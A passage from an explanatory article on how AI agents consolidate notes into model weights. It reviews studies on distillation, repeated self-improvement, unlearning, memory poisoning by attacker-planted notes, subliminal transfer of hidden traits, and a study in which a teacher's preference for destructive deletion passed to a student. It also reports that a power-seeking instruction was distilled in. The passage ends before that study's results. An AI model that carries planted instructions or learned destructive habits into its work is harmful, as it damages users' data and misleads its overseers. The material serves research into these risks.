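In one test, Lee and colleagues tried to separate remembering a text from reasoning about it. The model read four 24-digit strings of ones and zeros, and its cache was cleared after each one. It then had to give the first digit of each string after *t* rounds of Rule 110, which changes each digit according to its neighbours. With *t* = 0, the task is plain recall. Higher values require more steps of calculation but no extra storage, and there is no known general shortcut. The ordinary combined model's accuracy fell quickly as *t* rose, so storage space was not the main problem.

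At *t* = 32, a model with one pass reached about 10% accuracy after training on nearly five billion tokens. Two passes gave about 20%, and three or four gave more than 30%.

Another test described a loop of up to 75 points, with its connections listed in random order across four windows. After the cache was cleared, the model had to identify the point *k* steps after a given one. With one pass it made little progress on questions of four or more steps, and with two it stalled at eight or more. Only the model with four passes began to improve at 16 steps. The questions came after the reading, which makes this test closer to an agent's situation than one where the question comes first.

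The researchers then fine-tuned two existing models on arithmetic word problems with a lot of irrelevant text. This time the question came first, so the models could look for relevant details as they read. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Passes | Six operations | Eight operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron 2B | 1 | 74.2 | 35.1 |
| Jet-Nemotron 2B | 6 | 81.2 | 38.8 |
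| Ouro 1.4B | 1 | 41.9 | 21.0 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | 61.5 | 27.2 |

Extra passes often made little difference on problems with two or four operations because accuracy was already high. They helped more at six operations, but the gains were smaller at eight. Extra passes can also help with remembering. When Ouro's window was limited to the most recent 512 tokens, more passes raised accuracy on two-operation problems from 59.6% to 90.5%.

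The models in these comparisons train on the same amount of text, but training with four passes takes roughly four times as much computation as training with one, and can be unstable. A one-pass model with more layers or longer training might close some of the gap, and Lee and colleagues limit their claims to a fixed amount of training text.

The results suggest that some of an agent's consolidation is a form of reasoning. One pass may be enough to store a 50 MB server limit that is written in a log. But if the log only records that files of 80 and 51 MB failed while files of 45 and 50 MB succeeded, the agent has to infer the limit before the log is cleared.

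### The same words for rewriting text

Sleep-time compute, which Kevin Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses an idle period, but to produce text. Lee and colleagues describe a model that predicts what users will ask and works out useful results in advance. Behrouz and colleagues describe summarizing past context for the next session, and contrast this with training the model.

In *Entropic Memory*, Du and Zhao use "consolidation" to mean moving information from an agent's working buffer to a long-term store that it searches later. A formula borrowed from thermodynamics weighs an entry's usefulness against the disorder it adds, and entries are replaced partly at random. In a simulated environment where half the observations were noise, the agent's survival rate rose from 0.24 to 0.28. At 30% noise, the method only matched a simpler rule that keeps the most important entries. The method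 manages what the agent can retrieve and does not train the language model.

The "dreaming" features in agent products such as OpenClaw (open source), ChatGPT and Anthropic's agent service also work on text.

| Product | What dreaming reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats | A written profile that later chats use as context |
| Claude Managed Agents | A memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions | A new memory store |
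| OpenClaw | Daily notes, session transcripts and records of earlier searches | A long-term notes file, MEMORY.md, and a diary for people to read |

The ChatGPT profile is written in prose, with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI doesn't mention any change to weights in its description of the feature. For Claude, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* defines a memory store as a collection of text documents. A dream is a job in which a model reads and reorganises these documents, usually over minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges the normal price per token for it. None of the steps Anthropic describes trains a model.

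OpenClaw takes the vocabulary of sleep furthest, using it to label the stages of a filing system. Its *Dreaming* process, which runs at 3 a.m. by default, has light, REM and deep phases. The light phase removes duplicates and collects candidate notes, and the REM phase looks for recurring themes. The deep phase, the only one that changes long-term memory, decides what to add to MEMORY.md. OpenClaw runs REM before deep, whereas in the account of human sleep that Behrouz and colleagues follow, deep sleep consolidates memories first and REM sleep then builds on the result.

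The deep phase scores each candidate for filing mainly on how relevant it was in past searches (30% of the base score) and how often it has come up (24%). The rest depends on the variety of searches that found it, how recent it is, whether it recurs over several days, and how many concepts it covers. A note about the 50 MB limit that helped with several different uploads would score well, while a note that came up only once could fail the minimum requirements. The software also excludes candidates from untrusted sources and, by default, rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries.

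Reorganising text can make an agent much better at its work. Anthropic reports that the legal AI company Harvey found its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming, though this was Harvey's own test and few details are given. But in the theory of McClelland and colleagues, replay trains a second, slower learner. These products have no such learner, and each new session runs on the same weights with better notes. Anthropic still advertises the feature as a way to build "self-improving agents", which is fair if an agent consists of weights plus context, as Letta defines it, because the context does change.

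## How much survives the move, once and over repeated rounds

Training notes into a model's weights can fail in two ways. The model may keep only part of what it gained from the notes, or it may learn the lesson but get worse at something else. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures each failure separately.

### Two rates

The consolidation rate is the share of the notes' benefit that remains without the notes:

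(score after training, without notes − score before training, without notes) ÷ (score before training, with notes − score before training, without notes).

The retention rate covers tasks that the notes were not supposed to affect:

score after training ÷ score before training.

Suppose the coding agent completes 40% of a set of upload tasks without its notes and 70% with them. After training, it completes 64% without them. The notes added 30 points and training added 24, so the consolidation rate is 24/30, or 0.8. The agent's score on other tasks falls from 80% to 78%, so the retention rate is 78/80, or 0.975.

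A retention rate of 0.975 may be harmless for a single update, but an agent that consolidates every night could lose the same fraction each time. If each round multiplied the score by 0.975, a score of 80% would fall to 62% after ten rounds and 23% after fifty.

The consolidation rate divides by the notes' benefit, so it is unstable when the notes help only slightly. It goes above 1 if training helps more than the notes did, and below 0 if training makes the model worse. The retention rate rarely gets close to 0 on multiple-choice tests, because a model that has forgotten everything still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

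The notes also have to help the model before they are consolidated. When a model does well with a text and badly without it, Zhang and colleagues call this a memory failure, which consolidation can fix. If the model does badly even with the text, there is no gain to consolidate.

### How Cortex writes a context into the model

Cortex, which ByteDance's Seed research group and two Chinese universities released in October 2026, is a form of context distillation.

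With the context in its prompt, the model writes practice questions about situations where the context would matter, then answers them. For agent tasks, the training environment supplies the tasks instead, and only successful runs go into the training data. The method is off-policy because the student trains on these fixed outputs, using forward KL. A second loss term pulls the student's internal activations towards the teacher's at every layer.

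Cortex changes only one part of the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Earlier research linked factual knowledge to the feed-forward networks, so Cortex writes there, in one of two ways. The Synaptic version adds low-rank corrections to the existing grids of weights, like a LoRA adapter. The Structural version leaves those grids alone and adds *k* new channels beside them:

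*F*′(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + *D*[(*Ux*) ⊙ SiLU(*Gx*)].

Here *F* is the original network and *x* is the list of numbers for one token. *U* and *G* each compute *k* new numbers from *x*. SiLU is a smooth function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero, ⊙ multiplies the two sets of numbers pair by pair, and *D* turns the result into a correction to the output. With one channel per layer, this adds 0.74 million weights to a model of 14 billion. A developer can merge either version into the model.

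Which weights are changed seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues extended the low-rank version to the attention weights, both rates fell by about four points in a test with repeated updates. On a programming test, the Structural version's consolidation rate was 23 points higher than that of an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same data.

### Facts, manuals, personas and refusals

Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of context, including agents' experience, on models with 4 billion to 120 billion weights. The table shows results for the other four kinds on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each range covers the two versions of Cortex.

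| Context | Test | Consolidation rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 changed facts | Questions that use the new facts | 63–78% | 93–94% |
| Manuals for 15 new Python packages | 150 programming problems | 45–59% | 98–99% |
| An instruction to be power-seeking | Open-ended questions | 98–106% | 99–100%, fluency only |
| Instructions to refuse questions about ten subjects | Questions about those subjects | 97–100% | 76–83% |

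The low retention in the last row mainly reflects losses in closely related knowledge. Across three models, scores fell by 9 to 20 points on questions about neighbouring subjects, but by at most 3.3 points on a test of general reasoning. A model that learns a rule about one file server could similarly misapply it to other servers, and a general test would hardly detect the problem.

The model retained the power-seeking instruction better than the manuals. The procedure doesn't separate useful lessons from harmful dispositions, so a developer has to do that before training starts.

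Some contexts were harder to keep when many were put into one model. GPT-OSS-20B kept 91% to 93% of the benefit when each Python package had its own adapter, but 45% to 59% when all 15 packages were combined. Longer contexts were not always harder to keep. Qwen2.5-14B kept 66% to 74% of the benefit of 5,152 tokens of manuals, but only 35% to 57% of the benefit of 599 tokens of refusal instructions.

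The comparison methods included other forms of distillation, programs that edit individual facts, and hypernetworks such as Doc-to-LoRA. No other method beat both versions of Cortex on both rates in any of the 15 comparisons. The table lists each distillation method's consolidation rate, followed by its retention rate, on Qwen2.5-14B. Cortex's developers tried on-policy context distillation, Ye and colleagues' method, on the manuals and on agents' experience, but not on the facts. SELF-PARAM and SDCD also distil a text into a LoRA adapter.

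| Method | 15 manuals | 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex, Structural | 73.7 / 97.6 | 88.6 / 93.8 |
| Cortex, Synaptic | 66.1 / 98.8 | 90.8 / 97.6 |
| On-policy context distillation | 40.5 / 100.5 | not tested |
| SELF-PARAM | 29.1 / 97.8 | 20.9 / 99.9 |
| SDCD | 19.3 / 96.5 | 63.2 / 94.2 |

A method that barely changes the model can easily achieve high retention, so the two rates are best read together. Doc-to-LoRA had a different weakness, which was storing many facts at once. With Qwen3-4B, it kept 95% of the benefit of a single fact, more than Cortex did, but only 24% with 50 facts.

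### Fifty facts in a row

The 50 facts above went into the model in one batch. In the test closest to an agent's daily routine, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B the facts one at a time and trained after each, without revisiting earlier contexts. They repeated the sequence three times with different random seeds.

At the end, the Structural version had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%, while the Synaptic version had rates of 80.6% and 97.2%. Five methods designed for editing facts ended with consolidation rates between 12.6% and 28.5%. Four of them also damaged the model's ability to write, with 86% to 91% of answers getting stuck in repetition or running to the length limit, compared with under 1% for Cortex.

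The 88.9% is an average over three kinds of question, with very different results for each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the Structural version. The last column applies the formula to each row.

| Question | Before training | Fact in context | After 50 updates | Consolidation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the fact | 2.9 | 99.7 | 95.3 | 95% |
| Asks for it in other words | 4.3 | 97.7 | 93.1 | 95% |
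| Requires a further inference from it | 19.1 | 66.9 | 49.4 | 63% |

The model could repeat a new fact almost perfectly, but it lost more than a third of the context's benefit when it had to reason from the fact. The Synaptic version lost about three-quarters of it. An agent mostly needs to reason from facts such as the file limit rather than recite them.

Much of this result comes from Cortex's use of rehearsal. After each update, the program keeps the practice questions but throws away the context and the answers. Before the next update, the current model answers some of the old questions again, and the program adds these answers to the training data. Without this step, accuracy on a fact after 25 later updates fell from over 96% to 40.5% for the Structural version and 8.0% for the Synaptic one, even though each update added its own new weights and left all the earlier ones frozen. Freezing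 a memory's weights does not protect the memory, because later updates change the inputs that reach those weights and what the model does with their outputs.

The store of old questions holds 100, and each fact adds at most two, so it has just enough room for the questions from 50 facts. A longer sequence would eventually force the program to drop questions, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test what happens then.

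### Agents' experience is less predictable

The facts were a convenient case because each came in a text of 43 to 141 tokens, had an answer a grader could check, and contradicted none of the others. An agent's lessons, by contrast, are about what to do and when, and some go out of date.

Zhang and colleagues summarised runs from 140 games in ALFWorld, a household simulation, into notes on action formats, successful strategies and common mistakes. They trained the models on 23 to 40 successful runs and tested them on 134 games in new environments. In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of games completed and the second is the retention rate on general knowledge, factual questions and mathematics.

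| Model | No notes | Notes in context | Synaptic, no notes | Structural, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 / 100 | 84.6 / 86.5 | 91.8 / 87.6 | 93.0 / 88.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.2 / 100 | 92.5 / 98.7 | 93.0 / 23.0 | 89.6 / 95.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 / 100 | 97.3 / 96.0 | 98.8 / 94.2 | 97.8 / 95.2 |

The trained models mostly did better than models with the notes, with consolidation rates of up to 133%. This is probably because the trained models learned from successful runs, while the models with notes had only the summary.

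The 23.0 is the most alarming number in the table. This model completed 93% of its household-task games, but its score fell from 86.6% to 36.1% on general knowledge and from 71.4% to zero on competition mathematics. Testing only household tasks would have made the update look successful.

Qwen2.5-14B lost about 12% of its other abilities in both versions. The notes caused a similar loss when they were in the context during those other tests. However, a developer can leave household notes out of the context for a mathematics session, while notes in the weights are present in every session. With on-policy context distillation, the same model completed 82.3% of games, a consolidation rate of 91%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

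A second agent test, on customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms, went badly. GPT-OSS-20B completed 60.3% of tasks without notes and 64.7% with them. After training, it completed 62.0% with the Structural version and 56.3% with the Synaptic one. The formula gives consolidation rates of 38.5% and −92.3%, but the notes had raised completion by only about four percentage points, so neither rate is very informative. It is safer to conclude that training on the notes didn't reliably help.

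All of these agent results come from a single round of training. The long sequence of updates used only facts.

### A good rate can hide a damaged skill

The consolidation rate measures how the model performs without its notes, so it doesn't detect the problem Wang and colleagues found when they gave trained models the original text again.

In one setting, Qwen3-4B won 5.5% of Sokoban games without guidance and 43.0% with it. After on-policy distillation, it won 51.8% without guidance, a consolidation rate of 123%, which is excellent by the usual measure. But with the guidance restored, the model won 40.6%, slightly less than it had with guidance before training, so it had lost all the benefit of reading it.

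Wang and colleagues also count how often the restored text turns a correct answer into a wrong one, which they call harm. On medical questions, restoring the instructions turned 15.7% of Llama-3.2-3B's correct answers into wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, the figure was 15.9%, but overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the text (61.6% and 61.7%) because the text also corrected about as many wrong answers.

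Some of this harm is due to chance. On the medical questions, the model always chose its most probable token, so only the text could change its answer. In the games and the mathematics test, it picked tokens partly at random, so a second attempt under identical conditions would also have turned some wins into losses. In Frozen Lake, the harm rate was 41.2%, but it would have been about 47% if wins with and without the text were unrelated, so the measured rate is weak evidence about the text's effect.

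With the same 8-billion-weight teacher, harm on a test of recognising offensive text rose as the student grew from 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. The larger students also wrote longer answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that small differences build up over more tokens.

If an agent consolidates once, the simplest remedy is to delete the note. Repeated consolidation is harder because the model from one round becomes the teacher in the next, where it has to act on a new set of lessons in its context. If training has weakened its ability to do that, each round starts with a worse teacher.

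### Three rounds of web research

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, looked for this kind of decline over three rounds with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The agents answered difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code, in up to 100 steps. In each round, the current model attempted questions, a model summarised those runs into lessons, and distillation moved the lessons into the weights. DeepSeek-V4, which is much stronger than the Qwen models, usually wrote the lessons, but in some runs the Qwen model wrote its own.

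They compared three choices.

General lessons, which stated a strategy or a common mistake, lasted better than specific lessons, which kept the details of the run they came from. In a sample of specific lessons, 74.4% included a web address or domain and 93.9% included something particular to one question. With specific lessons, the model improved in the first round and then fell below its untrained level. The 50 MB rule is a specific lesson by this standard because it includes a number and a named server. The general version would be to check for a size limit when an upload fails. That version should last longer in the weights, but the agent would have to go through a failed upload to rediscover the number.

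The teacher can see the same lessons throughout a run (fixed injection), or a model can pick the lessons that suit each step (step-by-step injection). With step-by-step injection, for example, advice about checking evidence appears only once there is evidence to check. When Qwen3-4B wrote its own lessons, it scored 23.2% on the WebWalkerQA test after one round with fixed injection and 31.2% after one with step-by-step injection.

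The gap was much wider after three rounds. Models trained with fixed injection answered without using any tools in 63.82% of cases, while those trained with step-by-step injection never did. Chen and colleagues explain that a teacher given every lesson at once is given advice about finishing before the search has begun, so the student learns to finish early.

The student generated the on-policy research runs, and the teacher generated the off-policy ones. Of the teacher's runs, only those that reached the right answer were used to train the student.

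The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WebWalkerQA for Qwen3-4B without lessons in context. The untrained model scored 16.6%.

| Injection | Training | Author of lessons | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | On-policy | DeepSeek-V4 | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| Fixed | Off-policy | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| Fixed | Off-policy | Qwen3-4B | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
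| Step-by-step | On-policy | DeepSeek-V4 | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Step-by-step | Off-policy | DeepSeek-V4 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| Step-by-step | Off-policy | Qwen3-4B | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation gives strong gains in one round but fails to sustain them. This is broadly right, but "collapse", their word for what happens over repeated rounds, fits some results much better than others. On-policy training with step-by-step injection had the best first-round result, then fell by 3.5 points but stayed far above the untrained model. The two runs that ended below the untrained model both used off-policy training with fixed injection. How the lessons were given to the teacher therefore mattered more than whether training was on-policy or off-policy.

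The method that stayed stable combines general lessons, step-by-step injection and off-policy training. With it, Qwen3-4B's score on GAIA, a second test, rose from 29.8% to 33.3% between the first and third rounds, while the on-policy version fell from 28.8% to 25.6%. The third test, in Chinese, was so hard that every version scored under 7%. With Qwen3-8B, off-policy and on-policy training ended only 2.4 points apart on WebWalkerQA.

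The model also kept its ability to use lessons under this recipe. When Qwen3-4B wrote its own lessons, the model from the second round scored 28.5% without them and 31.3% with them. After two rounds with fixed injection, the model scored 18.7% without lessons and 9.0% with them. Wang and colleagues found the same damage, and here it carried into the next round because the damaged model was the next teacher.

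Part of the difference between on-policy and off-policy training may come from filtering, because only the off-policy runs had been filtered for correct answers. Run length is another factor. After one on-policy update, the student averaged 21.9 turns per question, compared with 2.5 for the untrained model and 4.5 for the teacher. The teacher then made many of its corrections on long, unfocused searches that the teacher model would never have started.

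### Two grid games, with the opposite result

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ran a similar loop and saw steady improvement. The team, which included several developers of on-policy context distillation, used the games Frozen Lake and Sokoban with the rules withheld. The model plays, writes down the rules and good strategies it infers, trains on those lessons with on-policy distillation, and plays again with its new weights. No one tells it which games it won, although it sees game messages when it hits a wall or reaches the goal.

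Success rates rose in each of the two or three rounds for models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. On Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B also needed less reasoning, and by the third round its answers were about 70% of their original length.

Dong and colleagues also compared on-policy and off-policy training over two rounds on Frozen Lake. The model trained on-policy won more games throughout. In a separate test, its ability to follow instructions stayed close to the original level, while off-policy training clearly reduced that ability. These results are almost the reverse of those in web research.

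| | Web research | Grid games |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | Up to 100 steps | Up to 5 moves |
| Models | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B |
| Rounds | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Author of the lessons | DeepSeek-V4 or the student | The student |
| What the student writes in on-policy training | A whole run | One move from a recorded position |
| Filter on off-policy examples | Correct answers only | None |

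The last two rows may explain most of the disagreement. In the games, the program recorded positions before training started, and the student wrote only the next move from one of them, so it couldn't drift off course over 20 turns. Off-policy training in the games used everything the teacher did, including its mistakes, whereas in web research it used only the teacher's successes. On-policy training seems to work when the student stays near situations the teacher can handle, and off-policy training seems to work when the teacher's failures are filtered out. Neither group tested the two explanations separately.

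Cortex fits with this. It is off-policy, and it lost almost nothing over 50 facts, but it rehearsed old questions before every update.

The two groups agree about the lessons themselves. In Sokoban, Qwen3-4B won 7.5% of games unaided. Putting raw records of past games in its context raised the win rate to 10.9%, but training on them raised it only to 7.8%. Extracted lessons raised it to 18.2% in context and 21.4% after training. In the terms defined above, the model kept 9% of the benefit of the raw records and 130% of the benefit of the lessons.

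Lessons written by a stronger model may help, as long as they draw on the student's own experience. In web research, lessons that DeepSeek-V4 wrote from the student's runs led to better final scores than lessons the student wrote itself. In Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B reached 31.1% with its own lessons but only 22.7% with lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B. Those lessons apparently came from the larger model's games, and Dong and colleagues suggest that they described strategies the small model couldn't carry out.

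### Does the improvement compound?

Self-improvement compounds when each round makes the next one more productive. A better agent has better experiences, writes better lessons and learns more from them. Dong and colleagues describe their loop as this kind of "virtuous cycle".

In the web research results, by contrast, most of the gain came in the first round. With DeepSeek-V4's lessons and the stable recipe, Qwen3-4B gained 14.0 points on WebWalkerQA in the first round, 0.1 in the second and 2.4 in the third. With its own lessons, it gained 12.4, then lost 0.5, then gained 1.5. Keeping the first gain for three rounds is an achievement, given how the other versions fared, but the gains show no sign of accelerating.

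Even the first jump was not entirely the model's own work. Putting its self-written lessons in the untrained model's context raised its score only from 16.6% to 18.5%, about 2 points, compared with 12 from training. Much of the remaining gain probably came from filtering for correct answers, which requires questions whose answers people already know. It is also unclear which model taught the student when DeepSeek-V4 was involved. In the main text, Chen and colleagues describe the teacher as the student model with lessons in its context, but in an appendix they say DeepSeek-V4 wrote the teacher's runs. If the appendix is right, those students were partly copying a stronger model.

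The games are better evidence for a self-sufficient loop, since the model wrote its own lessons and had no answer key. In Frozen Lake, success kept rising in the second round for all three model sizes. But its grid has only nine squares, and the models won few games at first because nobody had told them the rules. They could gain a lot by working out a few rules, and after that they had little left to learn. Two or three rounds are too few to show where success levels off.

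These were also small models by the standards of late 2026. Larger models write better lessons and make better use of their context, so they might keep improving for longer, but they might also pick up bad habits faster. The experiments show that a loop of this kind can run for a few rounds without performance collapsing, if the lessons are general and are checked against something outside the loop, such as an answer key or a game's feedback. In the web research experiment, all three tests were about web research, so nobody checked whether the three rounds had weakened the models' other abilities.

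## What consolidation changes for reading, deleting and undoing a memory

The people responsible for an agent need to know what it has learned and sometimes need to remove a lesson. Suppose the 50 MB rule turns out to be false, as in the earlier example of the nearly full disk. If the rule is a line in a notes file, someone can fix it in a minute. After consolidation, the fix depends on where the developer wrote the rule and which records they kept.

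| Task | Saved note | Separate adapter | Merged adapter or full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lesson | Open the file | Question the model, or read the rehearsal data | Same |
| Trace its source | Check the date and session, if the software recorded them | Possible only if the developer kept the rehearsal data and its sources | Same |
| Correct it | Edit one line | Train again on corrected data | Train again on top of the old lesson |
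| Delete it | Delete the line and any copies | Unload the adapter, along with everything else in it | Restore an earlier model, or try to train the lesson out |
| Test what it affects | Run the same tasks with and without the note | Run the same tasks with and without the adapter | Compare with a saved earlier model |

Deleting a note can be harder than the table suggests. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may have copied the note's information into summaries, search indexes and caches, so deleting the original line may leave copies behind. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that research on deletion deals almost entirely with weights and neglects copies in agents' memory stores.

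Still, the software can record every session that loaded a note, so an overseer can look up which uploads the note might have influenced. A lesson in the weights is present in every session, and the log doesn't show which answers it changed. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because it can recite rules it doesn't apply and fail to mention rules it does.

### Training a lesson out again

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. One method, gradient difference, minimises

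(loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set).

The minus sign pushes the model away from the answers it should forget. KL minimisation keeps this push but replaces the first term with a penalty for changing the model's probabilities on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted answers as responses a user has rejected.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to models that had learned 4,000 answers about 200 invented authors. The aim was to remove the answers about ten authors and keep those about the other 190. The table shows how much the models' answers overlapped with the reference answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

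| Model and authors | Before unlearning | Gradient difference | KL minimisation | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten to remove | 49.8 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 190 to keep | 50.2 | 48.7 | 50.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, ten to remove | 43.6 | 20.9 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, 190 to keep | 43.4 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 24.7 |

No method made the models forget the ten authors without also damaging their knowledge of the authors they were supposed to keep. NPO lowered Llama's score by 22.8 points on the ten authors and by 15.8 points on the others. On Qwen, KL minimisation damaged both groups almost equally. Gradient difference had the best ratio of the three methods on Qwen, lowering the score on the ten authors by two points for every point lost on the others. On Llama it did little damage to the others, but lowered the score on the ten authors by only 6.3 points.

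The results don't clearly show how much the models forgot. The score counts words shared with the reference answer, so an invented answer in the right style gets some credit, and there is no comparison with a model that never learned about the ten authors. After KL minimisation, adding an external memory raised Qwen's score on those authors from 16.8 to 30.1. Lin and colleagues interpret this as the memory restoring removed answers, but they also say that the memory held no records of those authors. The score on the other authors rose more, from 19.1 to 48.8, so the records may simply have helped the model word its answers better.

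A model that stops giving an answer may still have the information in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which further training recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge. Storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to shrink a model, can also bring some of it back. Newer methods may do better. *KUDA* (2026) reports one that withstood lower precision and prompts designed to extract the removed knowledge, but neither test involved further training.

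An agent that consolidates every night keeps training after a memory is deleted, so the most important test is whether the deletion survives further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the form of the sentences, as a hidden cause of unlearning failures. If that holds for agents, a pipeline that writes all its rehearsal data in one question-and-answer format could gradually bring back a deleted lesson, even if none of the data mentions it.

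### Deleting the data and training again

A more reliable way to delete a lesson is to retrain the original model without that lesson. The pipeline from Dennis and colleagues is well suited to this because each cycle trains a fresh adapter on facts from all the conversations so far and leaves the original weights unchanged. To delete the 50 MB rule, a developer could remove its 40 to 60 exchanges from the training data and run the next cycle as usual.

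This works only if the developer can find all those exchanges, and the pipeline, which reads each log three times, may have recorded the rule under three different names. It also gets slower as the history grows. Four long conversations took about 1.5 hours to train on. If training time rises in proportion, a year of 250 such conversations would take almost four days, which is too long for a nightly job. The developer would probably train each new adapter on top of the last one instead, and could then no longer delete a memory this cleanly.

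Another option is to limit each record's influence during training. Differential privacy adds noise to training so that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that if one fact appears in *k* records, the general guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε. With ε at 0.1, a single record can change a probability by at most 11%. For a fact that appears in 50 records, ε becomes 5, which allows a factor of 148. Repeating a fact helps a model learn it but makes the fact harder to protect, unless the developer designs the noise for the whole group of records.

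### Notes and weights can restore each other

An agent that stores memories in both notes and weights can restore a deleted memory by itself. Suppose a developer deletes the note about the 50 MB limit but leaves the rule in the weights. The next day the agent splits an 80 MB file, and the log records the limit as the reason. That night the agent reads the log and writes a new note. Similarly, if the developer removes the rule from the weights but overlooks a note containing it, the next training run can use that note and put the rule back.

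Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this "backflow". Their method cleans both places in a fixed order:

1. The software puts the memory on a blocklist, so searches can no longer return it.
2. It follows a record of which summaries and reflections came from that memory. It removes those with no other source and marks the affected reflections as outdated.
3. It trains the model to answer questions about the deleted material as uncertainly as a network with random weights, while ordinary training on other examples protects what the model should keep.

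Deletion starts with the memory so that the training in step 3 can't pick the information up again from a note. Wang and colleagues report a 24.8% improvement in privacy on medical questions, with accuracy above 90%. The method depends on the record in step 2, which has to exist before anyone asks for a deletion.

### From an occasional mistake to a habit

A false note does harm only when the software loads it and the model acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems against notes planted by an attacker. All five were vulnerable, but the notes reached later tasks much more often in some than in others, partly because the systems process text differently between storing and retrieving it.

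Xu and colleagues give a simple model of how the risk builds up. If each contact with outside content has a probability *p* of leaving a harmful note that the agent can later retrieve, the probability of at least one such note after *N* contacts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the cumulative probability reaches 63% after 1,000 contacts. The formula assumes that the contacts are independent and that nobody finds or deletes the notes, so checks on what the agent writes or retrieves would lower the figure.

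Consolidation removes the retrieval step. A false 50 MB upload limit in a notes file might affect only the few uploads for which the agent retrieves the note. In the weights, it can affect every upload, including uploads to servers the note never mentioned. The training examples also tend to leave out context that would help someone doubt the limit, such as the date, the nearly full disk, and that the agent guessed the limit from a few attempts. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general danger of reuse, in which information that was harmless in its original setting can become unsafe once it lasts longer, applies more widely or carries more authority.

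But consolidation also gives the developer another chance to catch a bad note. Xu and colleagues observe that when an agent saves notes automatically, a planted instruction can affect later sessions without any training. To reach the weights, it must also get past any filters and tests the developer runs first. If it gets through, they expect it to be harder to find and to affect more of the agent's work.

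### Traits that the training data doesn't show

Reviewing the rehearsal data would catch many bad lessons, but a model can also pick up traits that no reader would find there. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A script discards any output containing more than numbers and separators. The researchers then train a second copy of the model, which was not given the instruction, on the remaining lists. This copy becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

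This closely resembles context distillation, except that the teacher's outputs are unrelated to the text in its context. If an agent writes rehearsal data about file uploads while its context also contains a planted note on another subject, some effect of that note could reach the weights even if none of the training examples mention it. Generating the data with only the relevant lesson in context would be safer.

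Which model writes the rehearsal data also matters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers did not see subliminal learning when the teacher and student came from different base models. This favours using a different base model to write the data, as Dennis and colleagues did with Claude and Qwen, over training an agent on its own outputs, which is riskier.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests with Qwen2.5-7B, it depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. With a rank-32 adapter, training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt,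 the share was 12.9%. This fragility is only partly reassuring, because most of the consolidation methods described so far use LoRA adapters, and a developer who tests with a different system prompt from the one used in training would see almost none of the effect.

### Unsafe habits in agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same effect in agents. They trained a teacher to prefer deleting things, then had it plan harmless tasks such as reading files and writing reports. They filtered out every plan that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool. They trained a student on the remaining plans, then tested it on ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action.

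In the first column of results below, the models only wrote a plan. In the second, they could investigate first, and their actions took effect in a simulated environment. All the models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

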